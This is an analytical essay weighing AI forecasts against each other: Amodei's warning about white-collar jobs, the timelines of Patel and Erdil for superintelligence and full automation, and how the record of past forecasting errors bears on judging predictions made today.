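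The evidence since the warning is mixed. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. This is compatible with Amodei's warnings, because McCrory was describing the first 14 months of a period that runs to 2030, though Fortune (2026) saw the two as in sharp tension. The 19% employment gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs supports Amodei on the direction of change, but it is far smaller than the half he warned about.

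*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, September 2026) described three Anthropic scenarios for the American job market. The "one in five" figure referred to the following four years. These scenarios are not independent support for Amodei's warning, since both come from the same company.

The main objection to an estimate of 20% or less is that its starting point is too low. Earlier machines could do only a few office tasks, and AI can do many, so decades without mass unemployment from automation may be a poor guide to its effects. Someone who starts at 20% for this reason, and also uses a ratio of 4, ends at 50%. Disagreement about the warning is therefore mostly about how closely AI resembles earlier automation, and less about Amodei's credibility.

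### Patel and Erdil on full automation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

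Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself, in an "intelligence explosion", and become better than any human expert before 2029.

The gap between 2030 and 2040 exaggerates their disagreement, because the dates refer to different things. Patel forecasts capability. Full automation, taken literally, also requires companies to build enough machines, including robots for physical work, and customers to accept them. Someone could agree with Patel about 2030 and still expect full automation to take until 2040.

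Past forecasts do not provide a useful base rate for judging one made today. Every forecast of human-level AI whose target date has passed has been wrong, but this would be true at any time before human-level AI arrived. Although the record is good evidence that people misjudged the date, it is poor evidence of how much longer human-level AI will take.

Patel expects other fields to follow mathematics. METR's trend for software tasks somewhat supports this. But a program can check a proof and run software, whereas a company may need years to find out whether a strategy or a new drug works. AI may improve more slowly where it gets less feedback.

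If Fye and colleagues are right, Patel's forecast is also more likely to succeed because its horizon is shorter. Under their 30% rule, Patel's forecast would count as correct if the event came between roughly 2029 and 2031, and Erdil's would if full automation came between 2036 and 2044. Both forecasts would fail if both events came in 2033, which falls between the two ranges.

A good short-term record would not settle how much weight a forecast deserves, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament suggests. Counting the people who have recently moved their forecasts to earlier dates does not help either, since ten of them may have done so for a single reason, such as the same advances in mathematics.

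A reader with no strong basis for preferring either forecaster could give them equal weight. Suppose "expects" means a 60% chance for Patel's claim about 2030. A straight line between Erdil's 20% before 2029 and 50% by 2040 gives about 25% by the end of 2030. The average is a little over 40%. The estimate is crude because Erdil's two figures describe different events, but it is high enough to justify preparing for Patel's claim to come true without counting on it.

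New Space Economy recommends attaching earlier checkpoints to long-range claims, and Patel's forecast that AI will match the best AI researchers by about the end of 2028 can serve as one. If that does not happen, the estimate for 2030 should fall sharply, but if it does, Erdil's date of 2040 will look much too late.

### Which past cases are comparable?

The record of AI forecasts that came too early is weak support for moving every new AI date later. Muehlhauser went through histories of the field in 2016 to test this reasoning. He found that hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. The false alarms about human-level AI therefore belong mostly to one episode, in which a small group of founders made the best-known forecasts.

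The case for discounting forecasts is stronger when they concern deployment. Market analysts, production engineers and car companies also gave dates that were too early, though they had little in common with AI's founders. Money may have been part of the reason. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled in 1982 that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was scarce. AI companies today have to raise far larger sums.

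Others would correct forecasts in the opposite direction. Tournament forecasters and AI researchers have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2021, and Todd found the same for 2025 and 2026. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that most prophecies are "far too conservative" because people extrapolate in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Correcting for this would have improved forecasts of computer hardware but made the founders' forecasts of human-level AI even worse.

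Correcting the two forecasts for different past errors can put Patel's date after Erdil's. The highest robot forecasts of the early 1980s came true about 15 years late, nearly tripling the expected wait. Stretching Patel's four years by the same factor gives about 2038. The Putnam milestone in mathematics took nine years instead of the 35 that AI researchers expected in 2016. Shrinking Erdil's 14 years in the same proportion gives 2030. Both examples are extreme, but both happened, and each has something in common with the forecasts in dispute.

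A better approach is to correct each forecast for the errors in similar past forecasts. A forecast of next year's score on a mathematics test resembles the recent forecasts that were too low, while a forecast that robots will be working in half of all warehouses by 2030 resembles the market forecasts that were too high. Human-level AI is harder to place because it is a capability but includes much work that nobody has a good test for.

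How much weight a forecast deserves depends in large part on what AI still lacks. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that progress would require conceptual breakthroughs, and he put the need at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. If AI still needs ideas that nobody has had, the forecasting record of the field's founders is the closer comparison, because they could not predict when discoveries would come either. Recent trends are the better guide if more computing power and better training are enough. AI that can do research makes the distinction less clear, since it might supply some of the missing ideas itself.

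Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a correction that would have improved last year's forecasts may make current ones worse. In Epoch AI's survey for 2025, for example, adding 20 points to every forecast would have corrected the Cybench forecast but made the FrontierMath forecast less accurate. Patel has already moved to an earlier date because AI progressed faster than expected, and a reader who moves that date earlier again for the same reason counts the faster progress twice.
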